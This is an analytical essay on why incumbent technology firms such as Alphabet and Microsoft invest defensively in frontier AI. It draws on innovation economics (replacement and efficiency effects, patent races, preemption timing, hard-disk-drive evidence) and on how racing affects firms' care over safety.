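# Defensive investment by incumbent technology firms and the frontier AI race

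## What makes an investment defensive, and why it could matter for safety

A defensive investment is one that a firm would not make if its existing profits were safe from rivals. Defensive investment is one explanation for how much large technology companies now spend on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Apple all earn large profits from older businesses, such as web search, advertising, office software and phones, and these models could take some of those profits away. If fear of that loss drives much of the spending, it also helps drive the race between AI developers, and it may change how much care they take over safety.

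Alphabet, Google's parent company, funds a product that competes with its own most profitable one. Classic Google Search answers a query with a page of links and places advertisements among them. AI Mode, Google's newer search service, uses a language model to write an answer, so users have less reason to look through the links. Search brought in $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026, just under half of Alphabet's revenue, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10% as Google's AI search struggles* (2026) reported that AI Mode earns less per query than classic search, though Alphabet did not disclose how much less. Growth in search revenue slowed from 17% in the previous quarter to 12%. Slashdot's *Google Struggling to Make AI Mode Searches Pay* (2026) quotes Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business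 officer, attributing part of the slowdown to "lower monetization" in AI Mode.

*Google’s Embrace of AI Is Backfiring Spectacularly* (Landymore, 2026) quotes a marketer who cut a client's monthly spending on search advertisements from $2,000 to $500 and now buys space on streaming services and Reddit instead. Search advertising also fell below half of Alphabet's revenue for the first time, because Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and AI services, doubled its revenue in a year. Search revenue was still growing, so Landymore reads too much into the figure by treating it as a bad sign.

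Schindler justified the push for AI Mode to investors by saying that most of its queries are additional ones, and that many come from people who are just starting to decide what to buy, whom Google could not easily reach before. On that account, AI Mode is ordinary growth that has yet to pay off. The other explanation is defensive: people who want a written reply will get it from ChatGPT if Google does not supply one.

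### The test: what a secure firm would spend

An incumbent is a firm with large existing profits that AI could take away. Its legacy profit is what it earns from its existing business before AI changes the market. A challenger has no such profits at stake. These labels depend on the market. Microsoft, for example, is an incumbent in office software and a challenger in web search.

Whether an investment is defensive depends on a counterfactual. Take everything the firm now spends on AI, and subtract what it would spend if no rival could touch its legacy profit while the technology and the wishes of customers stayed as they are. The difference is defensive investment. For Alphabet this means imagining that nobody could ever leave Google Search. AI Mode would then have to earn its keep through extra queries and extra advertising, after the cost of running it and after whatever it takes from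 classic search. Alphabet might still build it, but perhaps later and on a smaller scale. (Economists have names for the two pulls on such a firm. The replacement effect is its reluctance to launch something that eats into its own profits, and the efficiency effect is its willingness to outbid a challenger in order to keep a monopoly.)

In *meet the new economy, same as the old economy*, Dan Davies discusses Google's plan to turn its search box into an AI-driven one, which he expects to be useful but doubts will bring in much money. Google would lose users at once if it charged for search. It already gets as much money from advertisers as they have to give, and if people spend longer on Google, they mostly spend less time on other sites that also sell advertising. Davies therefore looks for the return in the profit that the spending protects. In his example, a firm earns 100, and its profit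 will fall to 90 if it makes a large capital investment and to 50 if it doesn't.

The firm can no longer keep earning 100. It will earn 90 if it invests and 50 if it doesn't, so the investment is worth up to 40 to the firm, even though it is a loss compared with today's profit. Davies doesn't say what the investment costs. If it costs 30, the firm is left with 60, which is more than the 50 it would have by doing nothing. If it costs 45, the firm should let the old business shrink. The firm would have spent nothing if the 100 had been safe, so by the counterfactual test the whole 30 in the first case is defensive.

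The economist Brad DeLong (2026), in *CROSSPOST*, agreed with Davies. In DeLong's view, companies' AI spending mainly buys users' attention, which they can sell to advertisers, and some protection for their existing platform-monopoly profits. Davies also concludes that if a lot of AI investment is of this kind, it is a negative-sum game between monopolists, but does not try to measure how much is. Defensive investment can still be useful. Davies likes the new search box and counts the benefit as consumer surplus, a gain to users that never shows up as revenue.

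One objection to this picture came from a commenter on Davies's post, who accepted that Google was protecting its search monopoly but doubted that the other AI companies were after the same money, because an employer who pays for a tool that reads files and runs software is buying something search engines never offered. A second objection is that the predicted drop has not come. Forrester's *GenAI Is Rebuilding Search, And Google is Still Winning* contrasts the many announcements of Google's death with 19% growth in search revenue in the first quarter of 2026. That growth is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test compares Google's profit with what it would have been without AI search, not with last year's profit. Revenue could have risen because the defence succeeded or because the threat was never serious.

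### Three motives for the same data centre

A company may build a data centre to protect an old business, as in Davies's example. It may also build one to keep rivals out of the new market for AI, or because customers are waiting to pay for the capacity, and an outsider can't tell which by looking at the building.

At an earlier stage of the boom, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital used the word "Defense" for cloud providers' motive of keeping rivals out. Land, electrical power, diesel generators and liquid cooling systems were all scarce, and if one company did not secure them, another would. If Microsoft and Amazon bought up the supply, smaller firms might never get another chance. This motive differs from defensive investment as defined above. A cloud provider that buys up scarce generators is protecting profits it hopes to make in a market that is still forming, and it would have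 that motive even if all its legacy profit were secure. The two motives overlap where the provider's AI customers are also its old cloud customers.

Demand from paying customers is easier to see in the accounts than a defensive motive. Google Cloud's revenue reached $30.71 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its operating income rose to $11.12 billion from $3.59 billion a year earlier. Xinhua attributes the growth to business demand for AI infrastructure and services. Alphabet would still want to build for those customers even if its search engine faced no threat.

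It is hard to separate the defensive part of a single purchase from the rest. About two thirds of Alphabet's capital expenditure in that quarter went on servers and networking equipment, and the same kind of server can answer AI Mode queries or run a cloud customer's model. Poor returns do not prove that an investment is defensive either. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, found solid revenue in some layers of the AI industry and, in others, capital expenditure running ahead of what customers pay. A firm protecting its legacy profit would show the second pattern, but so would a firm with no legacy profit that had overestimated demand.

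### The firms and what each could lose

Alphabet has the most visible exposure, because chatbots answer the same questions as its search engine. It could also gain from AI through its cloud business and its Gemini models. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said one billion people use the Gemini app.

Microsoft earns its legacy profit from office software, Windows and cloud computing. An AI agent that drafts reports and fills in spreadsheets could reduce how many people need a software licence, or could become the program they open first. Microsoft has long backed OpenAI, but the two have become competitors. Enders Analysis' *Where will AI land*, written before the two companies had settled their long-term relationship, described ChatGPT agent as moving OpenAI further from Microsoft. Amazon has its online shop and the largest cloud business. Shoppers could start ordering through someone else's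 assistant, and cloud customers could follow the best AI models to another provider.

Meta depends on advertising on Facebook and Instagram, so anything that draws people's attention elsewhere threatens its business. TechSpot reported that it planned a $95 billion stock offering to help pay for AI. Apple's profit depends on the iPhone and the fees it collects from apps, which could be threatened by a new device or by an assistant that makes the choice of phone matter less. Meta is working on AI hardware that, according to Enders Analysis, is intended to eclipse the smartphone.

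OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and xAI (Grok), by contrast, began as challengers. xAI is now part of SpaceX, but language models do not threaten SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses, so having a rich parent company does not make xAI an incumbent in the sense used here.

The leading labs now have something to lose too, however. Streeter, in *Neither boom nor bust*, mentions a valuation of $750 billion for OpenAI. That valuation reflects expected profits rather than legacy profit, but the owners could lose it just as surely if a better model appeared elsewhere. Some challengers are also building the kind of business they set out to displace. Forrester observes that the companies supposedly killing search are racing to add advertising and commerce to their own AI products. A lab that depends on subscriptions and advertising would have an old business to protect from the next wave of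 models.

### Speed, care and the size of the stake

In a race, a firm's earnings depend on how far it is ahead of or behind its rivals, as well as on what it has built. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines an AI race as rapid development and deployment for strategic or economic advantage, and adds that this increases the risk of unsafe releases. It is better to leave that claim out of the definition, because whether racing makes AI less safe, and by how much, needs to be investigated.

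In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model how speed and safety can conflict. Two firms each choose a speed of development between zero and one. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed below one. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the risk stays constant or grows as the firm gets further ahead of the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Each firm therefore keeps the whole commercial benefit of going faster, while its rival bears part of the risk.

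In practice, safety and competition conflict over time and resources. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that a company that holds back a model for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor. Many of the harms from a bad release also fall on people who are neither the company's customers nor its shareholders. Chips and researchers assigned to safety are unavailable for making the next model more capable. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which dividing the industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. In an exchange quoted in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said in January 2026 that they would favour slowing down if every competitor did the same. A situation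 in which firms take more risk than they would jointly choose is usually called a race to the bottom.

Competition can also encourage safety, because customers want products that work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists liability and the benefits of reliable systems among the reasons rivalry does not always reduce safety. In the model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), competing firms that build products on a shared AI provider invest more in safety than would maximize their joint profits. Competition also lowers their profits, which leaves less money for safety. An incumbent with large profits from its legacy business would be less affected.

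A large existing business could make a firm more cautious about AI or more willing to take risks. One expert in the survey expected developers to want to avoid an "AI Three Mile Island", after the American nuclear accident of 1979, for fear of a backlash from the public and regulators. A company with billions of users and several other businesses would have a great deal to lose in such a backlash. It could also lose a great deal by falling behind, and there is some experimental evidence on how people act when they are behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up participants who chose each round between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps. Unsafe moves paid more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied the race. Players who were behind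 tended to choose the unsafe move more often than players who were ahead, and the best predictor of an unsafe move was that the opponent had just made one. These were exploratory findings from 338 people, after both of the planned hypotheses had failed, and the effect of being ahead was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis. The players also owned nothing before the race began, so the results bear on the fear of losing a race but offer little evidence about the fear of losing an existing business.

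Davies uses a numerical example to show how the two fears combine. Suppose a firm keeps a profit of 90 if it rushes and 50 if it is careful, but rushing brings some probability of a disaster that wipes out everything. Rushing raises the firm's expected profit as long as that probability is below 40/90, or about 44%. If the firm also earns 400 from businesses that AI does not threaten but a disaster would destroy, rushing still saves only 40 but puts 490 at risk, so the highest probability the firm would accept drops to about 8%. If the threat to the old business doubles, so that being careful would lose the firm 80, that limit rises to about 16%. A firm whose legacy profit was secure would gain nothing by rushing and so would accept no added risk, while a challenger that gets 40 by rushing and nothing otherwise would accept almost any risk.

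So an incumbent's willingness to take risks depends on how much of its profit it would save by rushing, compared with everything it would lose in a disaster. This comparison assumes that the firm can prevent the disaster by being careful itself. If a rival is going to rush anyway, the firm's care does less to prevent a disaster, and even the firm with 490 to lose has less reason to hold back.

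## Whether an incumbent or a challenger gains more from innovating

A firm's incentive to innovate is the profit it would earn with the innovation minus the profit it would earn without it. Economists have argued since the 1960s about whether that difference is larger for a firm that already dominates a market or for one trying to enter it. Much of the disagreement is about what the dominant firm expects to happen if it doesn't innovate.

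For example, an incumbent with a market to itself might earn 100 a year. If it develops a new product and sells it alongside the old one, it earns 120. If a challenger develops the new product instead, the two firms compete, and the incumbent earns 40 and the challenger 50. These figures are profits before the cost of research.

### A monopolist with nothing to fear

Suppose the challenger cannot make the new product. Innovating raises the incumbent's annual profit from 100 to 120, so it would pay at most 20 a year to innovate. A challenger that could make the product would pay up to 50, because it starts with no profit. Kenneth Arrow described this difference in 1962, and Jean Tirole later named it the replacement effect, because most of what the monopolist earns after innovating replaces money it was already making.

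Arrow's own case was narrower. As Gilbert explains in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (2006), a survey of the field, Arrow considered an invention that lowers the cost of making an existing product, assumed that only one firm could own it, and compared a monopolist with a firm in a competitive industry. Suppose the number of units buyers want is 100 minus the price, and each unit costs 60 to make. A monopolist charges 80, sells 20 units and earns 400. If an invention cuts the cost to 50, it charges 75, sells 25 units and earns 625, a gain of 225. In a competitive industry, the price before the invention is 60 and buyers take 40 units. A competitive firm that owns the invention can supply all 40 at just under 60 and make about 10 on each, so it gains about 400. The monopolist gains less because its higher price means it sells fewer units on which to save 10 each.

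In this example, the competitive inventor can't charge more than 60 because others can still use the old technology. If the invention cut the cost to 10, the inventor's best price would be 55, which nobody using the old technology could match. Such an innovation is called drastic. Whoever owned it would earn 2,025, but the monopolist would give up its old profit of 400 and so gain only 1,625.

The result is less clear-cut for new products than for cheaper processes. A monopolist that sells both the old product and the new one can set their prices together, for instance by raising the old price to move more customers to the new product, and the extra profit can outweigh the replacement effect. Moresi and Schwartz (2023), in *Product Innovation with Vertical Differentiation*, review when this happens. If the new product is a better version of the old one, a secure monopolist gains no more than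 an outsider would, but it can gain more if the new product appeals to different tastes. Moresi and Schwartz add that the monopolist can also gain more from a cheaper, lower-quality product, provided that everyone in the market already buys something. In the running example, the incumbent would gain more from innovating than the challenger if selling both products brought in more than 150 instead of 120.

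Whether people prefer AI search to a page of links is partly a matter of taste, since the same person may want a written answer to one question and links for another. But a search company charges users nothing for either, so it has no user prices to coordinate. It can only adjust the number and prominence of advertisements in each.

### A monopolist under threat

In *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982), Richard Gilbert and David Newbery changed one assumption, so that the challenger will get the innovation if the incumbent doesn't. The incumbent then compares the 120 it would earn with the innovation to the 40 it would earn without it, rather than to 100, and will pay up to 80. The challenger will still pay no more than 50. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, describes their model as a bidding game. With these numbers, the incumbent wins by bidding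 just above 50, which leaves it almost 70 instead of the 40 it would earn by losing.

The incumbent can outbid the challenger because one seller earns more than two competing sellers combined. Alone, the incumbent makes 120 from both products. If the two firms compete, the incumbent makes 40 and the challenger 50, or 90 in total, because each holds down the other's prices. The difference of 30 equals the gap between the incumbent's highest bid of 80 and the challenger's of 50. This is the efficiency effect, and it favours the incumbent whenever competition would reduce the industry's total profit.

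An incumbent might even buy an innovation and never use it. If the new product added nothing to its profit, so that it earned 100 with or without it, keeping the product away from the challenger would still be worth 60, which beats the challenger's 50. (The result assumes that the winner can't resell its rights, an assumption that Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, rejected.)

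Moresi and Schwartz give a formula that divides the 80 the incumbent would pay to innovate into two parts. A secure monopolist would pay 120 − 100 = 20. The threat of a challenger adds 100 − 40 = 60, the fall in profit that the incumbent avoids by innovating first. By this split, 75% of the incumbent's motive is defensive.

The defensive share of its spending depends on what a secure incumbent would have spent, so it need not be 75%. If the new product costs 15 a year to develop, a secure incumbent would develop it anyway, so none of the 15 is defensive. If it costs 50, a secure incumbent would not develop it, so all of the 50 is defensive. The threat changes the decision only when the cost is between 20 and 80. When a company can vary its budget, usually only part of its spending is defensive, and calculating that part requires knowing how much extra profit each extra dollar brings. Company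 accounts show a project's cost but neither of the two profits it should be compared with.

### When discovery is a matter of luck

In an auction, somebody gets the innovation immediately, and the incumbent loses its old profit of 100 whoever wins. But a research laboratory may spend heavily for years and find nothing, while the incumbent keeps collecting its old profit. *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Reinganum, 1982) adds this uncertainty to the contest and reaches the opposite conclusion about who tries harder, at least for drastic innovations.

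Models of this kind use a hazard rate, the chance of discovery per unit of time given that nobody has made the discovery yet. With a hazard rate of 0.2 a year, a firm working alone has about an 18% chance of succeeding in the first year and waits five years on average. Two such firms have a combined rate of 0.4, so the average wait for the first success is two and a half years. Spending more on research raises a firm's hazard rate, but each extra dollar raises it by less than the one before.

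If the innovation is drastic, the winner earns 120 a year for ever and the loser earns nothing. The efficiency effect disappears because the industry earns 120 whichever firm wins. At an interest rate of 10%, the winner's earnings are worth 1,200 today. This example uses a hazard rate of 0.2 for each firm and omits research costs, which are the same for both.

Etro's *Innovation by Leaders* gives a formula for what the unfinished race is worth to each firm. The formula divides what the firm can expect to receive per year while the race goes on by the sum of the interest rate and all the hazard rates.

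- Challenger: (0.2 × 1,200) / (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 480
- Incumbent: (0.2 × 1,200 + 100) / (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 680

The extra 100 is the profit the incumbent keeps earning until someone succeeds. A discovery today would replace the unfinished race with a prize of 1,200, a gain of 720 for the challenger but only 520 for the incumbent. Raising its own hazard rate by 0.01 is therefore worth 7.2 a year to the challenger and 5.2 to the incumbent. If both firms initially spent the same amount, the challenger would have more reason to increase its spending. The incumbent ends up investing less because its own success would end that profit sooner.

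Etro's equations imply that a firm should increase its research spending, z, until h′(z) × (V − W) = 1, where h(z) is the firm's hazard rate, V is the value of winning and W is the value of the unfinished race. At that point, one more dollar of research brings one dollar of expected gain. The incumbent has the larger W, so it reaches that point at a lower level of spending.

The same method works for the original numbers, in which the old product survives and the incumbent still earns 40 after losing. In *Market Structure and Product Innovation*, Gayle (2001) separates an incumbent's "profit incentive", here the 20 it would gain from innovating if it had no rival, from the "competitive threat", here the difference of 80 between winning and losing. In the race, the threat counts in proportion to the rival's hazard rate. With equal hazard rates and no research costs, the incumbent's incentive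 is proportional to 20 + 80k and the challenger's to 50 + 50k, where k is the rival's hazard rate divided by the interest rate. The table shows the value of an immediate discovery to each firm at three speeds of research.

| Hazard rate of each firm | Old product survives: incumbent | Old product survives: challenger | Drastic innovation: incumbent | Drastic innovation: challenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
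| 0.05 a year | 300 | 375 | 400 | 900 |
| 0.10 a year | 333 | 333 | 467 | 800 |
| 0.20 a year | 360 | 300 | 520 | 720 |

If the old product survives, the challenger has the stronger incentive in a slow race and the incumbent has it in a fast one. The switch happens when the hazard rate equals the interest rate. The incumbent behaves much like Arrow's secure monopolist when its rival is decades from success, and much like Gilbert and Newbery's bidder when the rival could succeed next month. If the innovation is drastic, the challenger has the stronger incentive at every speed, but its advantage shrinks from 500 to 200 as the race gets faster, because the incumbent has little reason to protect a profit that is about to end anyway.

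The literature survey in *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (2025) likewise credits Reinganum with showing that preemption is strongest when the innovation isn't drastic. Gilbert and Newbery replied at the time that uncertainty did not explain why their result differed from Reinganum's, and that the order in which firms move mattered more. Vickers reviewed the exchange and concluded that no assumption about the order of moves is entirely satisfactory when firms must set their research effort at the start and cannot change it later.

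### When anyone can join the race

Dominant firms do a great deal of research, which does not fit well with a theory in which they hold back. The fit is worse with free entry, because if new firms keep joining as long as there is money to be made, the incumbent in Reinganum's kind of race eventually does no research. Etro resolved this by letting the incumbent commit to research before the others, for instance by building laboratories or hiring researchers.

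Outsiders in Etro's model pay a fixed cost F to enter, and they keep entering until the expected profit from doing so is zero. If the incumbent cuts its research, another outsider enters to replace it, and the combined hazard rate doesn't change. The incumbent's research therefore doesn't affect how long its old profit lasts, and the replacement effect disappears. The incumbent spends until h′(z) × V = 1. An outsider stops earlier, at h′(z) × (V − F) = 1, because winning means giving up a place in the race that is worth F. So the incumbent does more research than any single outsider.

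With a fixed number of rivals, moving first has the opposite effect. Each firm in this race does more research when its rivals do more, and less when they do less. An incumbent that visibly holds back can therefore slow its rivals and keep its existing profit for longer, so it invests even less than it would if all firms chose at the same time. Etro concludes, counterintuitively, that a long-lasting monopoly may be a sign of open entry, and that constant turnover among market leaders may be a sign of barriers to entry.

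Frontier AI looks more like the case with few rivals, because chips, data centres and experienced researchers cost too much for a new laboratory to enter every time an existing one slows down. Under Etro's model, Alphabet would spend little if it saw chatbots as a drastic threat to search and believed that its competitors would slow down when it did. It actually spends a lot, perhaps because it doesn't expect competitors to slow down if it does, or doesn't expect search to vanish. Part of the money is also for cloud customers.

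### What happened to the makers of hard disk drives

In theory, the replacement effect and the efficiency effect work in opposite directions, and which is stronger is an empirical question. The most careful measurement comes from hard disk drives. Between the late 1970s and the late 1990s, the standard drive shrank in steps from 14 inches to 2.5, and at each step new firms entered and old ones disappeared. Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, asked why the established makers were so slow to adopt smaller drives. The title uses Clayton Christensen's term for the puzzle of successful firms that fail to adopt the technology that replaces them.

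Igami's 2013 draft of *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* uses 1,378 yearly records of individual firms from *DISK/TREND Reports*, a trade annual that covered practically every disk drive manufacturer in the world. Across all generations of drives, only about half of the incumbents made the next size, and those that did were about two years behind the new firms. Igami focused on the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998, because both sizes went into desktop computers and competed for the same buyers.

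Comparing dates can't show why the incumbents were late, since each of them faced several pressures at once. Igami therefore built a structural model of the decision each firm faced, estimated the unknown quantities from the data, and then simulated the industry's history with one pressure removed. Igami first used prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers would switch between the two sizes, and from that worked out production costs and the profit each type of firm would make with any given number of competitors. In the last step, incumbents choose each year whether to leave the industry, carry on with the old drives or pay to make the new ones, while potential new firms decide whether to enter, and all of them anticipate what the others will do. The estimated cost of adopting the new drive is the one that best fits the choices firms actually made.

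Igami measured the gap as the share of new firms that had adopted the 3.5-inch drive minus the share of incumbents that had, averaged over the first half of the period. In the draft, the gap was 10.3 percentage points. It fell to 5.3 points when Igami removed cannibalisation, another name for the replacement effect, by splitting every incumbent into two independent companies, one limited to the old drives and the other free to make the new ones. It widened to 16.5 points when firms ignored their influence on rivals' actions and so had no reason to preempt them. In the published version, cannibalisation explains at least 57% of the gap.

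Higher costs do not explain why the incumbents were slow to innovate. The draft puts their cost of adopting the new drive at 1.99 and that of new firms at 4.60, in the model's units. When Igami gave both the same cost of 3.30, the gap in innovation between them grew to 51.7 points. The new firms' figure also includes the cost of entering the industry, however. They could recover 4.00 by leaving, so Igami suggests that only about 0.60 of their cost was for the innovation itself. On that reading, new firms may have been better at innovating, even though incumbents could bring the new drive to market more cheaply.

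The timing of adoption also reflects preemption. In the estimated model, an incumbent's yearly chance of adopting the new drive rose to 37% just before demand took off, around 1988, and then fell to 1%. By then about a dozen firms were making the drive, so another had little to gain by starting.

These estimates depend on strong assumptions. Firms in the model foresee demand and production costs perfectly, and Igami had to choose an equilibrium where the model allowed more than one. The draft gives no standard errors for the adoption costs. The simulation without preemption also removes every other kind of strategic foresight, so it may overstate the effect of preemption alone. The percentages are harder to trust than the general finding that rivals led incumbents to innovate sooner, but their old product still made them late.

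Evidence from other industries is mixed. *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) cites three earlier studies in which challengers had stronger incentives to innovate than incumbents. Etro cites 1999 work by Blundell and colleagues in which firms with large market shares innovated more, particularly in pharmaceuticals. Gilbert's survey found little evidence that monopoly encourages new products, but modest support for the idea that large firms gain more from better processes because they have more output to apply them to. AI can be used for both new products and better processes. When Meta uses it to choose which advertisement to show, the improvement applies to billions of existing page views and replaces no product, so the size of Meta's business is a reason to invest. Google's existing business is instead a reason to hesitate when AI answers a query that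 would otherwise have led to a page of advertisements.

### Which assumptions fit AI

AI has not been a drastic innovation in web search so far, since the old product still earns a great deal. Within the AI market, last year's model also limits what a company can charge for this year's, because customers can stay with the old one. In office software, however, Microsoft would be close to Reinganum's case if agents made the spreadsheet unnecessary.

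The answer also depends on whether AI displaces the old product or makes it more valuable. In Gayle's model, incumbents tend to do more research than an outsider when the new product supports their existing one, and less when it displaces it. Gayle's examples are IBM and Microsoft. IBM, by some accounts, held back its personal computers to protect its mainframes and lost ground to firms such as Compaq. Microsoft kept innovating in both applications and operating systems because each helped to sell the other. Alphabet is in both situations. Better models threaten Google's page of search links, but they also bring customers to Google Cloud, where little or no replacement effect slows the company down.

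Uncertainty matters less once a rival product is on sale. Hard disk makers broadly knew which size was coming next, and once rivals were selling it, an incumbent could not keep it off the market. Alphabet has been in that position since ChatGPT appeared. It can't keep its existing profit by declining to build AI search, so the replacement effect there is now much weaker. For systems that nobody has built yet, the replacement effect should still slow incumbents down, but only a little if they expect a discovery soon. With a drastic innovation and a hazard rate of 0.05, which means an average wait of 20 years for a firm working alone, the challenger's gain from an immediate discovery is more than twice the incumbent's. At a rate of 0.5, or an average wait of two years, it is only about 16% larger.

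*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, shows when an incumbent can deter a rival by getting slightly ahead. If the prize can't support two firms' research and the follower can't overtake, even a tiny lead makes the follower give up, because it knows it will have to drop out eventually. The follower stays in if research has several stages and it could reach the next stage first, or if the leader learns of the follower's progress only after a delay. Both conditions are common in AI, so a small lead is unlikely to deter rivals. A new training method can change which laboratory is ahead, and outsiders often learn of a model only when the company announces it.

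The assumption that only one firm can win fits the AI race worst. Gilbert and Newbery's incumbent pays up to 80 because the payment keeps the challenger out altogether. No patent gives one company the exclusive right to sell a capable chatbot, and several companies sell comparable ones, so the incumbent's research improves its own position but does not remove the challenger. Suppose the challenger will launch the new product regardless, and the incumbent would earn 70 with its own version and 40 without. Innovating is then worth 30 to the incumbent, 10 more than it would be to a secure monopolist, and the defensive share of the motive drops from three quarters to one third. If fiercer competition left the incumbent with 55 instead of 70, innovating would be worth only 15, and the threat would make the incumbent less willing to invest than if it were secure. Davies's example of a firm that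 keeps 90 by investing and 50 by not investing is a similar case, since the investment limits the loss without preventing it.

AI also threatens several incumbents at once, and Vickers showed that this can remove their incentive to preempt a challenger. Suppose two established firms would each lose 30 if a challenger entered, and the challenger would gain 50. Together they would pay up to 60 to keep it out, but neither would pay more than 30 alone, and each would rather the other paid. In Vickers's model, a joint venture solves this problem except when the innovation is a major improvement. Alphabet and Meta both depend on advertising revenue, so if OpenAI took advertisers from both, each would benefit from whatever the other spent on holding it back.

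## Moving early to forestall a rival

An incumbent that has decided to develop a new product must decide when to launch it. Waiting usually makes the product cheaper or better, but the firm earns nothing from it in the meantime. With no rival, the firm can pick the date that best balances these gains against the lost income. If a rival might launch before that date and take much of the market, the firm may do better to launch earlier, a move economists call preemption.

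### How a race brings the launch forward

Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, modeled technology adoption as a game of timing. Two identical firms can each adopt a new technology once, at a cost that falls over time. Each firm sees immediately when the other adopts, and neither can commit in advance to an adoption date. A firm's total profit over the life of the technology depends on whether it adopts first or second.

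For example, moving first might be worth 2 in year 1, 5 in year 2, 8 in year 3, 10 in year 4, and less after that. Moving second is worth 5, whenever the first firm moves. A firm with no rival would wait until year 4 and earn 10.

If there are two firms, neither can safely plan to launch in year 4, because the other could launch in year 3 and earn 8 instead of 5. Planning to launch in year 3 is also unsafe, because the other firm could go slightly earlier. The undercutting stops at year 2, when moving first earns 5, the same as moving second, and neither firm would launch in year 1 to earn 2. So one firm launches in year 2, the other follows later, and both earn 5. Competition brings the launch forward by two years and costs the first mover half of the 10 it could have earned alone.

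When the firms are identical and the second mover gains nothing from a later first move, Smirnov and Wait (2018), in *Blocking entry in a timing game with asymmetric players*, give a shortcut for finding the date of the first move. It is the year in which the smaller of the two payoffs is largest, or the earliest such year if there is a tie. Here the smaller payoffs are 2, 5, 5 and 5, which gives year 2.

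The early launch hurts the firms but not necessarily anyone else. Customers get the product two years sooner, and *Innovation in a generalized timing game* (Smirnov and Wait, 2013) points out that a monopolist doesn't generally choose the best date for society either. None of these models includes the possibility that an early launch causes a disaster.

### When a firm has an old business to protect

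Now suppose one of the firms is an incumbent and will lose 3 of its legacy profit if the other moves first. Moving second is then worth 2 to the incumbent but still 5 to the challenger. The incumbent would rather lead than follow at any time after year 1. But the challenger has no reason to move before year 2, so the incumbent can wait until just before then and earn almost 5. Smirnov and Wait's 2018 paper reaches the same result for unequal firms whose payoff from moving first rises steadily up to its peak.

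If both firms are incumbents and moving second is worth 2 to each, neither can count on the other to wait until year 2. Each plans to move before the other until the first move falls in year 1, and both end up with 2. In general, the more eager firm moves just before the earliest date at which the less eager firm would move. Defence therefore mainly affects which firm moves first when only one incumbent is defending, but it also affects how soon that move comes when several are.

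Incumbents defending different markets could still hurry out the same kind of general-purpose model. Alphabet might do so because it fears for its search engine, and Microsoft because it fears for its office software. If Alphabet's only rival were OpenAI, the release date would depend mostly on how early OpenAI was willing to launch.

The replacement effect can slow the race. If launching first cost the incumbent 4 in old profit, moving first would be worth −2, 1, 4 and 6 in years 1 to 4, compared with 2 for moving second. The incumbent would prefer to follow until about a third of the way from year 2 to year 3. The challenger would move first, but it could wait until just before that point, slightly later than in a race between two challengers.

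An incumbent is therefore more eager than a challenger to launch only if it would lose more from a rival's launch than from its own. This is probably true of Google and AI search, since even an AI Mode query that brings in little revenue earns Google more than a query that goes to ChatGPT.

A firm may also launch something that isn't ready. Smirnov and Wait describe a case in which one technology is available now and a better one will come later. A firm that wants to wait for the better technology knows that its rival will launch before then, so it launches the poorer one even earlier to block the rival. They suggest this could explain why a phone company would hastily put together an updated model. This happens only when the firms have different payoffs. If the firms are identical, a lower payoff for moving second can only bring the launch forward or leave it unchanged, but if they differ,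 a change in payoffs can make the launch earlier or later.

### Reasons to wait

Preemption makes sense only if moving first is worth more than moving second. Dutta, Lach and Rustichini (1993), in *Better Late than Early*, studied products that improve the longer a firm works on them. Suppose one firm would earn 10 by launching in year 4, and the other could earn 12 by launching later with a better product. Neither would race to be first. In the paper's example, this happens when customers differ enough in how much they care about quality, since the two firms can then sell to different people. Otherwise, the firms race to launch first.

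In the model, the incumbent may well launch first, although both firms would rather launch second, with the better product. Launching displaces the incumbent's old product, so if it had to go first, it would choose a later date than the challenger would. The challenger can therefore show that it means to wait by letting its own best date for going first pass, leaving the incumbent to launch the basic version.

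But each firm in that model launches only once. AI companies replace their AI systems every few months, so a company that launches early can still sell a better one later. Waiting is therefore less attractive for them than for the firms in the model.

Waiting can also be sensible if a head start wouldn't last. Fudenberg and Tirole found that when preemption brings only a small gain, two firms may hold off and adopt the technology together late. Katz and Shapiro (1987), in *R&D Rivalry with Licensing or Imitation*, found that industry leaders tend to develop major innovations only if imitation is difficult. Rivals released their own chatbots within months of ChatGPT, which should have reduced the value of being first. But easy imitation also lets an incumbent limit its losses by responding quickly, so it is no reason to ignore a challenger that has already launched.

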